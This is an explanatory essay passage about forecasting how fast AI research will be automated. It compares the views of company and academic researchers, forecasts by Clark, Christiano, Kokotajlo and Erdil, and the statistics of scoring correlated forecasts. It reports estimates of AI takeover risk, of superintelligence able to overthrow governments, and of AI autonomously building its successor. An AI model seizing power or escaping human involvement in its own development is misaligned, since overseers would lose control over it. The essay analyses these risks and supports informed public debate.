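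Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they had seen one objection after another fail and that they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work. Academics described a culture where people reward criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI. The groups' views may also differ because people who believe strongly in fast progress tend to move to the companies, and because companies need to impress investors. The sample cannot show how common each view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

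The interviewers also asked which milestones would change people's minds. Several named longer tasks, and one thought it might take another five doublings to reach a 40-hour time horizon. The best public models reached about that length by November 2026, little more than a year later. Another suggested a tenfold uplift for AI researchers, which is close to what Cotra has since estimated for Anthropic. METR's assessment indicated that the loop still needed people, so passing these milestones does not show that the loop can run without them.

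Individual forecasters have given higher probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system that "could autonomously build its own successor". His forecast is about what a system could do, so it could come true even if companies kept people involved in developing AI.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, went further in November, speaking as a private citizen. Patel (2026) summarizes him in *Paul Christiano* as giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. Mowshowitz (2026)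 reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that he also saw a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if development continued as fast as possible.

Christiano's figures concern different events, so they can differ without contradicting each other. If a takeover required superintelligence and both one-year estimates assumed no slowdown, the estimates would imply that a superintelligent system had about a 30% chance of taking over.

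Some sceptics still expect longer timelines. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November discussion in which Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Both thought the probability was high enough that society needed a plan.

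### How much a good record is worth

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Erdil's forecast of 20% would score 0.64 if the explosion happens before 2029 and 0.04 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. The outcome will determine which forecast scores better, but one outcome cannot show which probability was more reasonable.

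More questions would help if they were independent. Suppose one forecaster always says 20%, another always says 50%, and the events happen 20% of the time. The first forecaster would need nearly 30 independent questions for their average lead to reach twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck.

Forecasts about AI are rarely independent. One better model can raise scores in mathematics and programming, lengthen time horizons and bring in more revenue. If n questions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they contain about as much information as

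n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 questions are worth about two. Much of Todd's comparison may therefore reflect a single fact, that the faster progress which began in 2024 continued. If progress had slowed instead, company leaders would probably have come last, and the superforecasters might have come first.

Everyone can see the result of a benchmark, but forecasts about recursive self-improvement may never resolve so clearly. A participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues pointed out that the more concrete a threshold becomes, the less closely it matches the danger people care about. METR's pilot tried to keep the broader meaning by relying on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge whether two models were equally capable. Analysts could still disagree about whether progress had tripled, as they can about whether to multiply the 2024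 speed-up by Anthropic's later one.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by asking its panelists what the panel will conclude later. Their answers can be scored, but they are predictions of other people's opinions. They are also hard to report correctly. The institute had to revise its report on the panel's launch after a critic found that it had misdescribed the results of one such question.

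A forecaster's excellent record may come from easier questions. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* revisits an August 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described the next five years. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) considers the essay's technical forecasts mostly right, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering and agents built on those chatbots. The essay's forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that politics, geopolitics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so success at extending technical trends will matter less.

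This is a good objection to forecasts of when a company will hand its research over to AI, since managers or governments could delay the handover. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of when AI will be able to do the research. Those are difficult because forecasters must judge what level of measured ability would be enough, and predicting benchmark scores correctly gives them little practice at that.

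AI systems may soon supply many more forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. General-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Researchers do not yet know how far this skill carries over to other kinds of question. Some of these are conditional, such as how much faster AI progress would become if models could do a month of research on their own. Researchers could test conditional forecasts on past cases where the condition came true, but there are hardly any such cases for the automation of AI research.
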